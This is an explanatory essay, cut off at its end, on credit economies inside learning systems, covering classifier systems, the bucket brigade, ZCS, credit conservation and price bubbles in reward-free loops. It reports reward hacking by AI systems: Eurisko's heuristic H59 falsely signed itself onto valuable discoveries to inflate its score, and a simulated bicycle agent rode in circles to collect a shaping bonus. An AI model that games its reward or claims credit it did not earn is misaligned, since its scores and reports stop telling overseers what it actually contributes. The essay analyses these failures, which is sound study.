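# Conserved credit economies inside learning systems and internal reward hacking

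## What is a credit economy inside a learning system, and what would it mean to hack one?

A credit economy is a learning system made of many small parts that pay one another for the right to act. Each part is a rule or a small program with a credit balance. When several parts could act, they bid, and the winner pays its bid to the parts that acted just before it. If a reward then arrives from outside the system, the part in charge collects it. Parts that take in more than they pay out act more often and, in many designs, leave copies of themselves. Parts that run out of credit disappear. In the 1970s and 1980s, the computer scientist John Holland built the first influential systems of this kind, which he called classifier systems. Researchers have returned to the idea several times since, most recently with language models as the parts that trade.

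A credit economy is appealing because no central process has to work out which part deserved what. The risk is that, as in real economies, a part may grow rich without doing anything useful. One proposed safeguard is conservation, which requires that the receiver of each internal payment gets exactly what the payer gives up, so no payment creates money.

### Reward, value and credit

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards and not from worked examples. At each step the learner, or agent, observes the state of its environment (the position on a chessboard, say, or the readings of a robot's sensors), chooses an action, and receives a new state together with a number, the reward. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. Training changes the policy so as to increase the total reward over time, with later rewards counting for less.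 A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less. The return from now on is

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

so with γ = 0.9 a reward of 100 that arrives on the third step counts as 81 today. The value function V(s) gives the return that the agent can expect on average if it starts in state s and follows its current policy. Nobody supplies the agent with this function, so it has to estimate it from experience. Many agents keep the estimate in a separate component, the critic: a learned function that predicts future reward and serves to train the part of the agent that acts.

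The starting point is external reward, which enters the learning system from its environment or trainer. It usually comes late, as one number for the whole system. Suppose a delivery robot runs on three rules: one picks up the parcel, one opens the door, and one puts the parcel down at the address. A reward of 10 arrives only after the drop-off. The drop-off rule is active when the reward arrives, but the robot could not have earned it without the other two. Working out how much credit each earlier action or component deserves for an outcome is called the credit assignment problem. The problem is both temporal (which of the last thousand steps mattered?) and structural (which of the components active at that step mattered?), and a system with many components faces both at once.

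Internal credit is a learning system's numerical record of how useful one of its parts is. Holland called it strength, and other designers have called it wealth or value. In a credit economy, payments between the parts are supposed to make this number accurate. If the robot's drop-off rule collects a reward of 10 and pays 8 to the door rule, and the door rule pays 6 to the pick-up rule, they keep 2, 2 and 6 respectively, so some of the reward reaches the rule that acted first.

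Credit also affects which new rules the system creates. A genetic algorithm, another idea that Holland developed, breeds new rules from old ones. It needs rules in a form it can cut and splice, typically strings of symbols, and a score for each rule, called its fitness. In the simplest version, the algorithm picks parents at random in proportion to fitness, so a rule with 30 percent of the total fitness becomes a parent on about 30 percent of the draws. Crossover then cuts two parents at the same point and swaps their tails: 110100 and 001011, cut after the third symbol, yield 110011 and 001100. Mutation changes an occasional symbol at random, and the offspring replace weak rules. The algorithm doesn't check why a rule's score is high. If the score is internal credit, a rule that gained credit without contributing anything breeds as often as a useful rule with the same credit, and its descendants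 may well inherit whatever produced the credit.

### Two ways to hack a reward

In external reward hacking, the better-known failure, the system as a whole earns external reward in a way its designer did not want, because the reward signal does not match the designer's intention. The system can still assign credit correctly among its parts, with each part receiving the right amount for its contribution to the exploit.

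In internal reward hacking, a part of the system gains internal credit without helping the whole system earn external reward. This can happen even when the external reward perfectly measures what the designer wants, because the fault is a mismatch between that reward and the credit the system assigns to its parts. Internal hacking shows up as a part's credit rising while external reward stays flat or falls, whereas external hacking raises the external reward and can be noticed only by examining the system's behaviour.

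Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat began at Stanford University in 1976, supplied an example of each. It was designed to discover new concepts and new heuristics, which are rules of thumb for making further discoveries (for instance, that an operator with a long record of success is worth trying to generalise). Lenat set it to design fleets for Traveller, a space war game with well over a hundred pages of rules, and its fleets won the national tournament in 1981 and 1982. Lenat admits in *EURISKO*, his 1983 account of the program, that the winning designs owed little to naval insight. Under the game's rules, for example, a hit on the crew cut the number aboard to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100. Eurisko therefore designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 aboard, so the first such hit still left enough people to run the ship. The organisers rewrote the rules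 after the first win to exclude such designs.

Whether that counts as hacking depends on whose intentions one considers. The game's designers had expected plausible fleets, but Lenat's stated goal was to win the tournament, and the program met that goal.

### Eurisko and heuristic H59

The internal case is less ambiguous. Eurisko stored everything it knew, including its heuristics, as units with labelled slots. One slot, called Worth, held a number from 0 to 1000. For many units, experience outside the bookkeeping determined this number. The unit for energy guns started with a Worth of 500 and fell to 100 because ships with enough armour proved immune to them in dozens of simulated battles. A heuristic's Worth likewise reflected its record. Lenat reports that Eurisko's most general methods, such as hill climbing, had fairly low Worths because they seldom produced a useful result.

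When several heuristics applied to a task, the program favored those with higher Worth, as well as those that were more specific, ran faster or were older. In the log of a run that Lenat (1981) saved on 20 March of that year, each task on the program's agenda carries a priority number, a list of reasons and a "CreditTo" entry naming one or more heuristics. The code of one heuristic, H1, sets the priority of a task it proposes by averaging H1's own Worth with that of the concept in question, so a heuristic with more Worth got more of the program's attention for its proposals. Credit could also lead to a heuristic's deletion. Another rule, summarized in the log as "Kill a concept that leads to lots of garbage", looks up the heuristics credited with newly made units and deletes one if its units have led to nothing and its Worth has fallen to 175.

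Eurisko synthesised a heuristic labelled H59, whose Worth quickly rose to 999. Lenat and his colleagues examined it with some excitement but could not at first see what was so good about it. By monitoring it carefully, they found that whenever a new conjecture of high worth appeared, H59 added its own name as one of the discoverers.

This is a nearly pure case of internal reward hacking. H59 discovered nothing and did not improve the program, yet its Worth, which should have measured its usefulness, was 999, just below the maximum. A brilliant heuristic would have had the same score, so people had to read the rule to tell the difference. H59 also added its name only to conjectures that already looked good. That selectivity would have protected it in a program that deleted heuristics credited with bad conjectures, though Lenat does not draw the connection.

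The problem was awkward to fix because Eurisko's heuristics had full access to the program's code, including any safeguard Lenat might write into it. They could also change Worths. In the 1981 log, the program makes a variant of the unit that describes the Worth slot by changing the unit's own Worth from 300 to 272. Lenat eventually set aside a small "meta-level" of protected code that the rest of the system could not modify. This access control kept heuristics from forging credit, but a heuristic could still have gained unearned Worth through permitted channels.

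Nearly all of this story rests on Lenat's word. In Johnson's (1984) *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, the heuristic searched the pool of new concepts for those with the highest Worth and wrote its name into the slot for their creator. But Johnson was a journalist who had interviewed Lenat, so his version doesn't independently confirm Lenat's. In the encyclopedia entry on the forum LessWrong, the heuristic names itself as creator of other useful heuristics and so gets used more often. The three versions differ on whether H59 put its name on conjectures, concepts or heuristics, but in all three it falsely claims authorship.

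For four decades, nobody outside could test any of this. In *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, the programmer White_Flame writes that the grand claims had "few eyewitnesses" and that Lenat kept the source code to himself. The files were password-protected in a Stanford archive until after his death in 2023. seveno4 has published a copy in the repository *EURISKO* that runs on a revived version of the original programming environment, so a determined reader could now try to produce another H59. The field's research habits at the time were also an obstacle. Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, called AM, Eurisko's predecessor, a methodological failure because nobody had studied the causes of its successes and failures.

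Still, the story is believable. The 1981 log confirms that the program credited heuristics by name and that Worth steered its attention, and H59 depended on both. Lenat also had little reason to invent an embarrassing bug. We can't tell from a single anecdote how often such rules arise, or how far H59 would have spread if Lenat had left it alone. He went through Eurisko's runs every twelve hours or so, removing heuristics he thought invalid and rewarding those he understood and liked, and he credited himself with about 60 percent of the tournament win.

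### If credit can only change hands

Eurisko had internal credit but no credit economy. In Lenat's telling, H59's Worth rose without any other unit's Worth falling. That suggests requiring every gain in Worth to be matched by a loss elsewhere, which is a different repair from the protected code.

The arithmetic is short. Over any stretch of time, for any one part,

change in credit = external reward collected + payments received − payments made.

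When we add this up over all the parts, internal payments cancel if the system conserves credit, because each one appears once as a gain and once as an equal loss. The total credit in the system then changes by exactly the external reward. For this to hold, any starting balance that the genetic algorithm gives a new rule must come from an existing account. This leads to the hypothesis that if parts can pass on internal credit but not create it, a part can gain only by raising external reward or by taking credit from another part.

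This prevents any part from creating credit from nothing, as H59 in effect did, and keeps the population's total wealth from diverging from what it has earned. The difficulty is that a part can still take credit from another part, and a credit economy that works as intended also depends on such transfers. The robot's door rule earns no external reward, so it rightly gets all its credit from the drop-off rule.

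Suppose the robot acquires a fourth rule, which only flashes a lamp and fires between the opening of the door and the drop-off. The drop-off rule now pays its 8 to the lamp rule, which acted just before it, and the lamp rule pays 7 to the door rule. The door rule's profit falls from 2 to 1, the lamp rule keeps 1, and the total is still 10. If each discovery in H59's system had likewise carried a fixed amount of credit to divide among its discoverers, H59 would still have gained from a false signature, but by taking credit from the heuristics that did the work instead of creating new credit.

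A part can also collect external reward without increasing the total the system earns. Suppose a clumsier drop-off rule enters the robot, handles parcels roughly and brings in 9 where the old rule brought in 10. If it bids 8.5 against the old rule's 8, it wins the right to act, collects 9, pays 8.5 to the door rule and makes a profit of 0.5, while the robot as a whole earns less than before. The new rule's income is all external reward, and the ledger shows no payment between it and the rule it displaced. The old rule could have kept its place by bidding 9 and still made a profit of 1, but conservation does not make it do so. That depends on how the parts set their bids.

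## How does the bucket brigade pass credit backwards, and is the credit conserved?

In Holland's classifier systems, a formula sets each rule's bid as a share of its strength, so a rule that grows stronger automatically passes more credit to the rules that acted just before it. Credit thus travels backwards from the rule that collects the reward to the rules that made it possible. The scheme is named after the line of people who pass buckets of water to a fire, and Holland describes it in a seven-page conference paper, *Properties of the Bucket Brigade Algorithm* (1985).

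### Messages, bids and payments

The rules communicate through a shared list of messages, each a string of 0s and 1s of fixed length. Detectors post messages that encode what the system senses, and rules post the rest. In *Method of controlling a classifier system* (1989), a patent by Holland and the computer scientist Arthur Burks, a rule's condition is a string of the same length that may also contain the symbol #, which matches either digit, so 1#0 matches 100 and 110. A rule has one or more conditions and an action part, which specifies the message it will post. Some of these messages drive outputs such as a robot's motors.

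One time step of the 1985 version runs as follows.

1. The program compares all the rules with all the messages on the list. A rule may bid if each of its conditions matches a message.
2. Each such rule bids b = c × r × s, where s is its strength, r is its specificity (the number of positions in its condition that are not #) and c is a constant well below 1, such as 1/8.
3. The highest bidders win and post their messages for the next step. The losers pay nothing.
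4. Each winner's strength falls by its bid. The rules that posted the messages it matched, which Holland calls its suppliers, divide that amount equally, so each of n suppliers gains b/n.
5. If a payoff arrives from the environment, all the rules active on that step receive equal shares of it.

Taken literally with c = 1/8, the formula lets a rule with more than eight specified positions bid more credit than it has, so a working program has to scale r down to a fraction.

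The formula includes specificity because Holland assumed that a rule requiring more information is more likely to suit the situation. Suppose a robot has a general rule for driving forward in a clear corridor and a more specific one for stopping when the corridor is clear but the floor is wet. At equal strength, the specific rule bids more and wins on wet floors. This also protects the general rule, which would otherwise have lost strength by bidding on an action that led to a loss.

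A rule pays its suppliers on one step and collects from its own customers on the next, so the program needs no record of which rules acted twenty steps ago. A rule stays solvent only if its customers pay it, on average, at least as much as it pays its suppliers. Those customers depend in turn on payments from their own customers, and the chain ends at the environment, which Holland describes as the system's "ultimate consumer".

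### Three rules and a payoff of 50

In an example chain of three rules, rule A responds to a detector message and posts a message that activates B, B's message activates C, and C's action brings a payoff of 50. Each rule starts with a strength of 100 and bids a tenth of its current strength.

On the first run, A pays 10 for the detector's message. No rule posted that message, so the 10 leaves the population. A then receives 10 from B, B receives 10 from C, and C collects 50. Only C ends the run with more than it started with. On the second run, C can bid 14, so B gains 4. On the third, B bids 10.4, so A gains for the first time, by 0.4.

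| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 100 | 300 |
| After run 1 | 100 | 100 | 140 | 340 |
| After run 2 | 100 | 104 | 176 | 380 |
| After run 3 | 100.4 | 111.2 | 208.4 | 420 |
| In the long run | 500 | 500 | 500 | 1500 |

C stops growing at a strength of 500, when its bid equals the payoff of 50. B then receives 50 on every run and grows until it also bids 50, and then A does the same. In *Credit Assignment in Rule Discovery Systems Based on Genetic Algorithms*, Grefenstette (1988) proved in general that once a chain has settled, all its rules have equal strength, however far they are from the reward. In Grefenstette's version, the program credits the last rule with only a tenth of the external reward, so a reward of 500 supplies the 50 and each rule's strength ends up equal to the reward.

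The bucket brigade eventually gives a rule at the start of a chain as much credit as the rule at the end, but it also eliminates every rule's profit. The delivery robot's rules kept profits of 2, 2 and 6 because their bids were fixed. Here, a rule that makes a profit grows stronger, bids more and so passes the profit back along the chain.

Grefenstette's proof assumes that all rules bid the same fraction of their strength. Under Holland's formula, a less specific rule bids a smaller fraction, so the bids become equal but the strengths do not. If B were half as specific as C, it would need a strength of 1000, twice C's, to bid the same 50. A genetic algorithm that picks parents in proportion to strength would then choose B twice as often as C, although B contributes no more to the payoff.

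### Slow credit in long chains

Credit moves back one link per run, so Holland estimated that it takes on the order of n runs to reach a rule n steps before the payoff. The first credit to arrive is small. In the example, C gets halfway from 100 to its final 500 after 7 runs, B after 17 and A after 27. Each further link adds about ten runs, so the first rule in a chain of eight would need nearly eighty to get halfway. Until then, its strength is a very poor measure of its usefulness, and the genetic algorithm may already have replaced it.

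Holland thought the problem less serious than it looks, because some rules can bridge a long sequence by staying active throughout it. His example is a plan for going home. The steps vary with where the car is and which errands need doing, but one general "going home" rule stays active from the start of the trip until the arrival, when it collects part of the payoff. The next time the plan begins, the general rule pays a higher bid to the rule that activated it, so that earlier rule gains on the second run however long the trip takes.

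Holland put no numbers on this, but under the formula such a rule loses strength quickly. A rule that wins on twenty successive steps and bids a tenth of its strength each time has spent 88 percent of its strength by the end of the trip, unless other rules pay for its messages along the way. Even if it then collected the whole payoff of 50, its strength would settle at about 57 after each trip, and it would pay the starting rule less than 6. To work well, a bridge therefore needs payments from other rules during the trip as well as a payoff at the end.

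The experiments were not encouraging. Grefenstette built a grid of 288 states in nine rows, with rewards from 0 to 1000 in the bottom row. The system started somewhere in the top row and moved down eight times, going left, straight or right each time. If it started in the corner, it had to go right on at least seven of the eight moves to reach the top reward, so the early decisions mattered. The system began with random rules and could keep at most 128 of them. A random walk earned 250 on average, and a classifier system with the bucket brigade learned to earn 468.

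A rival scheme called profit sharing earned 632. When a reward arrives, it charges every rule that acted since the last reward one bid and gives each a fraction of the reward directly, so the first rule in the chain gets credit on the first run. However, the program must remember which rules acted, and someone has to decide where each episode ends. Grefenstette also warned that the results depended on settings that nobody yet knew how to tune. Still, the score is awkward for anyone who hopes that conservation will make credit assignment succeed, because profit sharing doesn't conserve credit. Rules don't pay each other. Their bids disappear, and the program creates each rule's share afresh, so the credit it hands out grows with the number of rules that acted.

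Grefenstette linked the bucket brigade's poor score to earlier experiments by Riolo (1987), in *Bucket Brigade Performance*. According to Grefenstette, those experiments showed that classifier systems had trouble assigning credit over chains of about this length unless the experimenter added specially designed bridge rules. Bridges help, but Holland's argument assumes the system already has a suitable general rule, and in these experiments a person had to supply it.

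Other researchers tried to avoid long chains or supplement the payments. Wilson (1987), in *Hierarchical Credit Allocation in a Classifier System*, proposed dividing behaviour into levels. For example, entering a restaurant, getting a table and eating would form one short chain, and finding and opening the door would form another beneath it. Liepins, Hilliard and colleagues (1989), in *Alternatives for Classifier System Credit Assignment*, combined the bucket brigade with grouping of rules and a form of averaging backwards along the sequence. They got better results on simple mazes, but described their experiments as limited.

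### Where credit enters and leaves

In the three-rule example, the total rises by 40 on each of the first three runs, because 50 comes in as payoff and 10 goes out as A's bid for the detector message. The payments from C to B and from B to A don't change the total. In the long run, 50 comes in and 50 goes out on each run, so the total stays at 1500. If A could act without paying, the total would never level off, because A would keep gaining 50 on every run.

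Kwee, Hutter and Schmidhuber, in *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds* (2001), object that Holland's approach has no law of credit conservation and that "money can be generated out of nothing". Schmidhuber had designed his own credit-conserving systems in the 1980s. The objection cannot be about the payments in Holland's 1985 paper, since the suppliers receive exactly what the winner gives up. But a classifier system also changes strength in other ways, and those may not conserve it.

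The payoff is one such place. Bull and Hurst, in *ZCS Redux* (2002), point out that Holland's better-known 1986 presentation left out the equal sharing of payoff. If ten rules are active when a payoff of 50 arrives and each receives the full amount, 500 units of strength enter the system for 50 units of reward. A rule that merely happened to be active then takes nothing from the others, so they would gain no strength from its removal.

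New rules add more credit. Kwee and colleagues describe a system that removes bankrupt rules and gives their replacements an initial sum. Breeding can add even more. In the standard classifier system taught in Monash University's *FIT4012 Evolutionary Simulation and Synthesis*, each child receives the average of its parents' strength. Suppose parents with strengths of 200 and 100 produce two children. The children start with 150 each, the parents keep their strength, and the program deletes two weak rules with strengths of 20 and 10 to make room. Total strength rises by 270, more than five payoffs, without any external reward.

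Child rules spend their starting strength on bids, and it passes to the rules whose messages they matched. A rule whose message keeps attracting new child rules could therefore sustain itself on their starting strength, even if none of them ever led to a reward. Every transfer between rules would balance, so checking only those transfers would not reveal this.

Taxes remove credit from the system, and Holland and Burks describe three kinds. A head tax falls on every rule and gradually eliminates those that never bid, which would otherwise lose nothing. A bid tax falls on every rule that matches and bids, which penalises very general rules that bid often and seldom win. A producer tax falls on the winners, to discourage rules that fill the message list but rarely earn a reward. Even a light tax changes how credit spreads along a chain. If each acting rule in the example also lost 1 percent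 of its strength, A, B and C would settle at about 376, 413 and 455. The earliest rule would have the least strength, and the gap between the first and last rules would be wider in a longer chain.

Holland and Burks had an answer to the objection more than a decade before Kwee and colleagues raised it. Their system has a treasury, an account that gains whatever strength the rules lose and loses whatever they gain. Rewards and the starting strength of new rules come out of the treasury. Taxes, bids for detector messages and any strength left in deleted rules go into it. The total strength held by the rules and the treasury is therefore constant, and a reward only moves strength from the treasury to the rules that were acting.

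How much this constrains the system depends on whether the treasury can run out, since any set of books will balance if one account absorbs the difference. A treasury that could not fall below zero would make new rules and rewards compete for a limited fund, whereas one that could go into debt would hand out as much starting strength as a system with no treasury. In both cases, newcomers' payments to their suppliers would continue for as long as the treasury could fund newcomers. The objection is therefore right about classifier systems that create new rules' starting strength from nothing, but wrong about the patented design, at least as a matter of bookkeeping.

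ZCS, a later and simpler classifier system that Wilson published in 1994, treats the same events differently. It has no messages between rules and no treasury.

| Event | Holland and Burks | ZCS, as Bull and Hurst describe it |
|---|---|---|
| External reward arrives | The treasury pays the acting rules | A fixed fraction of the reward enters, and the acting rules share it |
| First rules in a sequence pay | The treasury collects | The payment disappears |
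| Program taxes rules | The treasury collects | The tax disappears |
| Two rules breed | The treasury funds the offspring | Each parent gives up half its strength |
| Program deletes a rule | The treasury collects what is left | What is left disappears |

Breeding in ZCS creates no credit, because parents give their offspring part of their own strength. A process called covering can add credit. When no rule matches the current input, or the matching rules are very weak, the program writes a matching rule with a random action and sets its strength to the population average. The new rule usually replaces a weak one, so the total credit rises by the difference in their strengths.

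### Two payment rules for ZCS

Two published descriptions of ZCS differ on how the system credits the rules that acted on the previous step. In both, the system takes the rules that match the current input and groups them by the action they recommend. It picks one group at random, with probability proportional to the group's total strength, and carries out that group's action. Each rule in the group then gives up a fraction β of its strength. Wilson set β to 0.2 and the discount factor γ to 0.71.

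In Bull and Hurst's description the money goes into a common bucket. The program multiplies the contents by γ and divides the result equally among the rules that acted on the previous step. If the acting group has a total strength of S, then

amount paid = βS, amount received = γβS.

A group with a strength of 200 pays 40, the previous group receives 28.4, and 11.6 disappears. Credit is therefore not strictly conserved, because payments can lose it, though they can't create it. The losses compound along a chain. With a reward of 1000, the last group settles at a strength of 1000, the one before it at 710, and the group seven steps before the last at about 91. In a maze with a long corridor, Bull and Hurst found that positions farther from the food had fewer rules, although the individual rules for the correct moves were about equally strong. Positions far from the food could support only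 a few rules because less credit reached them.

Cliff and Ross (1995), in *Adding Temporary Memory to ZCS*, describe a different payment. The acting group still gives up βS. But the program calculates what the previous group receives from the strongest group available at that moment, whether or not that group acted:

amount paid = βS, amount received = γβH,

where H is the strongest group's total strength. When the strongest group acts, H equals S and the two rules agree. When a weaker group acts, the previous rules can receive more than anyone paid. This happens whenever the acting group has less than 71 percent of the strongest group's strength.

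Suppose the rules for turning left have a total strength of 200 and those for turning right have 20. The program chooses right about one time in eleven. When it does, the right-turning rules pay 4. The previous group receives 2.84 under the bucket rule but 28.4 under Cliff and Ross's rule, so the latter creates 24.4 units of credit. None of that credit comes from the left-turning rules. They lose 20 under either payment rule, because ZCS taxes matching rules that were not chosen, and Wilson set the tax at a tenth of their strength. Even after the tax, total strength under Cliff and Ross's rule rises by 4.4 on a step with no external reward.

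Paying this way makes sense because the previous rules brought the system to a position where turning left is worth a lot, whether or not the program then tried turning right. The bucket rule cuts their pay tenfold when the program turns right, though they had no part in that choice. Cliff and Ross's version values the position by the best action available there, as does Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method. This gives the earlier rules a steadier estimate of what they achieved, but it pays them with credit that no rule gave up.

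The extra credit is also limited. Each time the previous group acts, it gives up a fifth of its strength and receives 28.4, so if the left-turning rules stay at 200, its strength approaches 142. Under the bucket rule, its strength would hover around 130 because the occasional low payment lowers the average. A payment rule can therefore create credit on particular steps and still keep strengths close to what they would be under a rule that creates none.

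The bucket rule is probably Wilson's original, because Bull and Hurst attribute to him the remark that payments shrink by 1 − γ on each step, which is true of the bucket rule but false of the other rule whenever a weak group acts. Cliff and Ross rebuilt ZCS and ran it in the two mazes Wilson had used, and their results agreed closely with his. If their program paid as their paper describes, its payments no longer balanced, but this did not noticeably change the number of steps the system took to reach the food.

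## Can a closed loop of rules make itself rich?

The surplus that Cliff and Ross's payment rule creates stays small because each group of rules soon passes on a share of what it receives. But if rule A's message activates rule B and B's message activates A, whatever one pays returns a step later, and the two could keep trading forever without the system achieving anything. Whether they could also grow rich depends on how the system accounts for their payments.

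### The accounting identity

In any learning system that keeps accounts in internal credit, over any stretch of time,

change in total credit = external reward + credit created − credit drained.

Balanced payments cancel out. When a payment doesn't balance, the difference counts as created or drained credit. Starting strength made from nothing also counts as created credit, and taxes and bids for detector messages count as drained credit.

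*A Local Learning Algorithm for Dynamic Feedforward and Recurrent Networks* (Schmidhuber, 1989) gives a version of this identity for a neural network whose connection weights serve as money. The network's units compete in small groups. When a unit wins, its connections to the next winners give up a fraction of their weight to the connections that activated the unit one step earlier. The sum of the positive weights therefore changes only when a payoff adds to it or when weight is lost at the input units, which have no incoming connections to receive it. This holds even if the network contains cycles.

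A loop is closed if its rules trade only with one another, no external reward reaches them, and the system neither creates nor drains credit in their accounts. Every term on the right of the identity is then zero, so the loop's total credit cannot change. This holds for loops of any length and any pattern of bids, so two rules cannot both get richer by raising their bids to each other.

That is all the identity proves. One rule in the loop can still gain at another's expense. A loop that isn't closed can take in credit from outside. For example, if a third rule matches A's message and wins, its bid adds credit to the loop. Even a loop whose total credit is fixed may survive and keep winning the right to act.

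### Two rules that pay each other

The formula in Holland's 1985 paper is enough to work out an example of such a loop, though the paper contains none. Suppose A and B each start with a strength of 100 and bid a tenth of their current strength. B has just acted, so A makes the first payment.

| | A | B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| A pays B 10 | 90 | 110 | 200 |
| B pays A 11 | 101 | 99 | 200 |
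| A pays B 10.1 | 90.9 | 109.1 | 200 |
| B pays A 10.91 | 101.81 | 98.19 | 200 |

After one lap the strengths are 101 and 99. In the long run, the rule about to pay has 105.26, the other has 94.74, and each payment is 10.53. The loop runs forever, and both rules stay solvent because each receives as much as it pays.

So the loop doesn't get rich, but it can still keep out a rule that earns reward. Suppose only one rule can act at a time, and a third rule, C, would earn an external reward of 5 whenever it acted. At a settled strength of 50, C bids 5 and loses to the loop's bid of 10.53 on every step, so the system indefinitely misses a reward of 5 per step while running two rules that earn none. A genetic algorithm that picks parents in proportion to strength would also choose each of A and B about twice as often as C, since their strengths average 100.

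A tax reduces the loop's total strength, but not every tax lets C displace it. If every rule loses 1 percent of its strength per step, the loop's total halves in about 69 steps. But C also loses 1 percent, so its bid stays at a little under half the loop's, and C never acts if the highest bidder always wins. Of the taxes that Holland and Burks describe, the one on winning rules works better here, because C loses nothing while it waits. If the tax takes 1 percent of the acting rule's strength, the loop's total takes about 131 steps to halve, but after about 140 steps its bid drops below 5 and C takes over.

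### When the seller receives more than the buyer pays

The loop can grow richer if sellers receive more than buyers pay. Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2020), in *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this can easily happen in a second-price auction, where the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Economists like this rule because, in a single auction, it makes an honest bid the best one. But suppose the seller receives the winning bid, since that bid is supposed to measure what the seller's work is worth. If the highest bid is 10 and the second highest is 8, the buyer pays 8, the seller receives 10, and the trade creates 2 credits.

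We can apply this to the two-rule loop, with an outside rule that bids 8 on every step and always loses. The first trade creates 2 units of credit. B then has 110, bids 11 and still pays 8, so the second trade creates 3 and the total after one lap is 205. Higher balances lead to higher bids, which create more credit, and the total passes 400 on the 33rd step even though external reward is zero throughout.

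The growth would be even faster if the rules could choose their bids, because a winner's bid doesn't affect what it pays. A could bid 90 and still pay only 8, while B would receive 90 and could do the same for A on the next step. Chang and colleagues call this distortion a market bubble, and they observed such bubbles in their experiments with auctions of this kind.

### Balanced books and arbitrary prices

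Conservation prevents that kind of growth, but it doesn't make prices correct. In the original loop, rules A and B trade at 10.53 only because they started with 100 each. Had they started with 1000 each, they would trade at 105.3, and money would still be conserved. The price reflects how much money the rules were given and doesn't measure what their actions earn.

Take the price of a state to be what a rule pays for the right to act there. A price is self-consistent if the buyer can expect to break even, which means that

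price now = reward + γ × price at the next state.

Economists use the same equation for shares, with dividends in place of rewards. In *Bubble Economics* (2023), it follows from the assumption that traders leave no riskless profit unclaimed. If we apply the equation n times in a row, we get

p₀ = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿpₙ.

Everything before the last term is the discounted reward that the state leads to. The last term is the discounted price of an eventual resale. In *Rational Bubbles Attached to Real Assets*, Hirano and Toda (2024) define a bubble as the gap between an asset's price and the present value of its dividends. There is a bubble only if the resale term doesn't shrink to zero as n grows, in which case part of the price is, in their words, "backed by nothing".

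On a loop without rewards, only the resale term is left. With two states,

p₁ = γp₂ and p₂ = γp₁, so p₁ = γ²p₁.

If γ is 1, the equation becomes p₁ = p₁, which is true for any price, so a loop can hold a price bubble of any size while every payment still balances. If γ is below 1, the only solution is a price of zero.

Schmidhuber's neural version has the same gap. He describes his network as stable when every connection gives up exactly as much weight as it receives on the next step, and he takes this balance to mean that the predictions "meet reality". He is right about a chain that ends in a payoff, because the payoff fixes the last prediction and the last prediction fixes the one before it. In a loop without reward, the predictions only have to agree with each other, so A and B satisfy the stability condition at 10.53 and would also satisfy it at 105.3.

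Xuan, Bozkurt and colleagues (2024), in *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives*, show how such a price leads to a wrong decision. They study agents that learn tasks written in formal logic, such as visiting a certain place repeatedly. In their example, the agent chooses once between two actions. One leads to a state where it succeeds forever, which their reward scheme scales to a value of 1. The other leads to a dead end, where it loops and earns nothing. They apply no discount in the dead end, as several earlier papers had also allowed, so the equation for its value is V = V. The correct value is 0, but 2 also solves the equation, and an agent that uses 2 picks the dead end.

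Neither Xuan and colleagues nor Schmidhuber describes the example as a market, but it is easy to translate into one. Suppose the rules in the dead end trade the right to act at a price of 2. A rule that leads there can bid 1.5 and resell at 2, outbidding the useful rule, which can't afford more than 1. It makes a profit of 0.5 on a run in which the system earns nothing, and all of that profit comes from other rules' accounts.

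### What removes the bubble

A discount can reduce the money in the loop or only the prices. In ZCS, the receiver gets only 71 percent of what the payer gives up, so the discount removes money with each payment. Applied to the loop of A and B, it would halve the total in about 45 steps. A discount can instead be applied to the bids. If each rule bids 0.9 times the last price it received, a price of 10 falls below 1 after 22 steps, which ends the bubble while the rules still have 200 between them. Holland's rules can't do this because they bid a fixed share of their strength, so their prices fall only if the money does.

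A discount rules out a constant price above zero, but not a rising one. With γ at 0.9, a price that rises from 10 to 11.1, then 12.3, and so on satisfies the break-even equation at every step, since each buyer resells for just enough to make up for the discount. Conservation does help here, because the two rules have only 200 between them and the price would exceed that on the 29th step. No buyer could pay it, so the previous buyer would take a loss, and a rule that could foresee this would not have bought in the first place. A reward-free loop therefore needs both a discount and a fixed money supply for zero to be the only price that can last. Rules that learn only from their own gains and losses might still keep buying at rising prices for a while.

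A final date also works if the bidders take it into account. On the last step nobody will buy the next state, so the right to act is worth only the reward it brings. The right to act one step earlier is worth only that step's reward plus this amount, and so on back to the first step. Chang and colleagues prove a formal version, in which it is always a Nash equilibrium for every agent to bid the true value of acting, meaning that no agent can gain by changing its bid alone. If the task has a fixed length, this is the only equilibrium left after repeatedly removing bids that never do better than some alternative and sometimes do worse. They do not prove this uniqueness for endless tasks.

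Holland's rules don't reason backwards from a deadline, so it affects them only through their balances. Suppose each run of the loop lasts 20 steps and begins with A responding to a detector message. B pays A on the last step and gets nothing back, but this only moves credit within the loop, so the total stays the same. The loop loses credit at the start of each run, when A pays for the detector's message. The total falls by about 5 percent per run and is below half after 13 runs. If A could start without paying, the deadline would not reduce the total.

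A cost for every step has a similar effect. If acting costs 1, the two equations become p₁ = p₂ − 1 and p₂ = p₁ − 1, which together require p₁ = p₁ − 2, so no constant price fits. More generally, even without a discount, the value equation has exactly one solution if some policy is sure to reach the goal and every policy that might never reach it has an infinite expected cost from at least one starting point. *Stochasticity Is Not the Hard Part* (2026), a paper on the order in which to teach topics that build on one another, relies on this result, although its own problem is easier because every permitted policy eventually reaches the goal.

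One can also set the values in a loop by hand. Xuan and colleagues prove that, without a discount, their equation gives the right values if the value of every state in an inescapable, reward-free loop is fixed at zero. But someone must know which loops those are, and an agent that learns by trial and error generally doesn't at the start. A rule's own payments never provide enough information to identify them.

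### The bicycle that rode in circles

Designers of reinforcement learning agents encountered the same problem with reward shaping. When the real reward comes late, they often add small bonuses for apparent progress. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, the agent earned a bonus whenever it headed towards the goal and paid no penalty when it headed away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, collecting the bonus on the half of each circle that led towards the goal and losing nothing on the other half.

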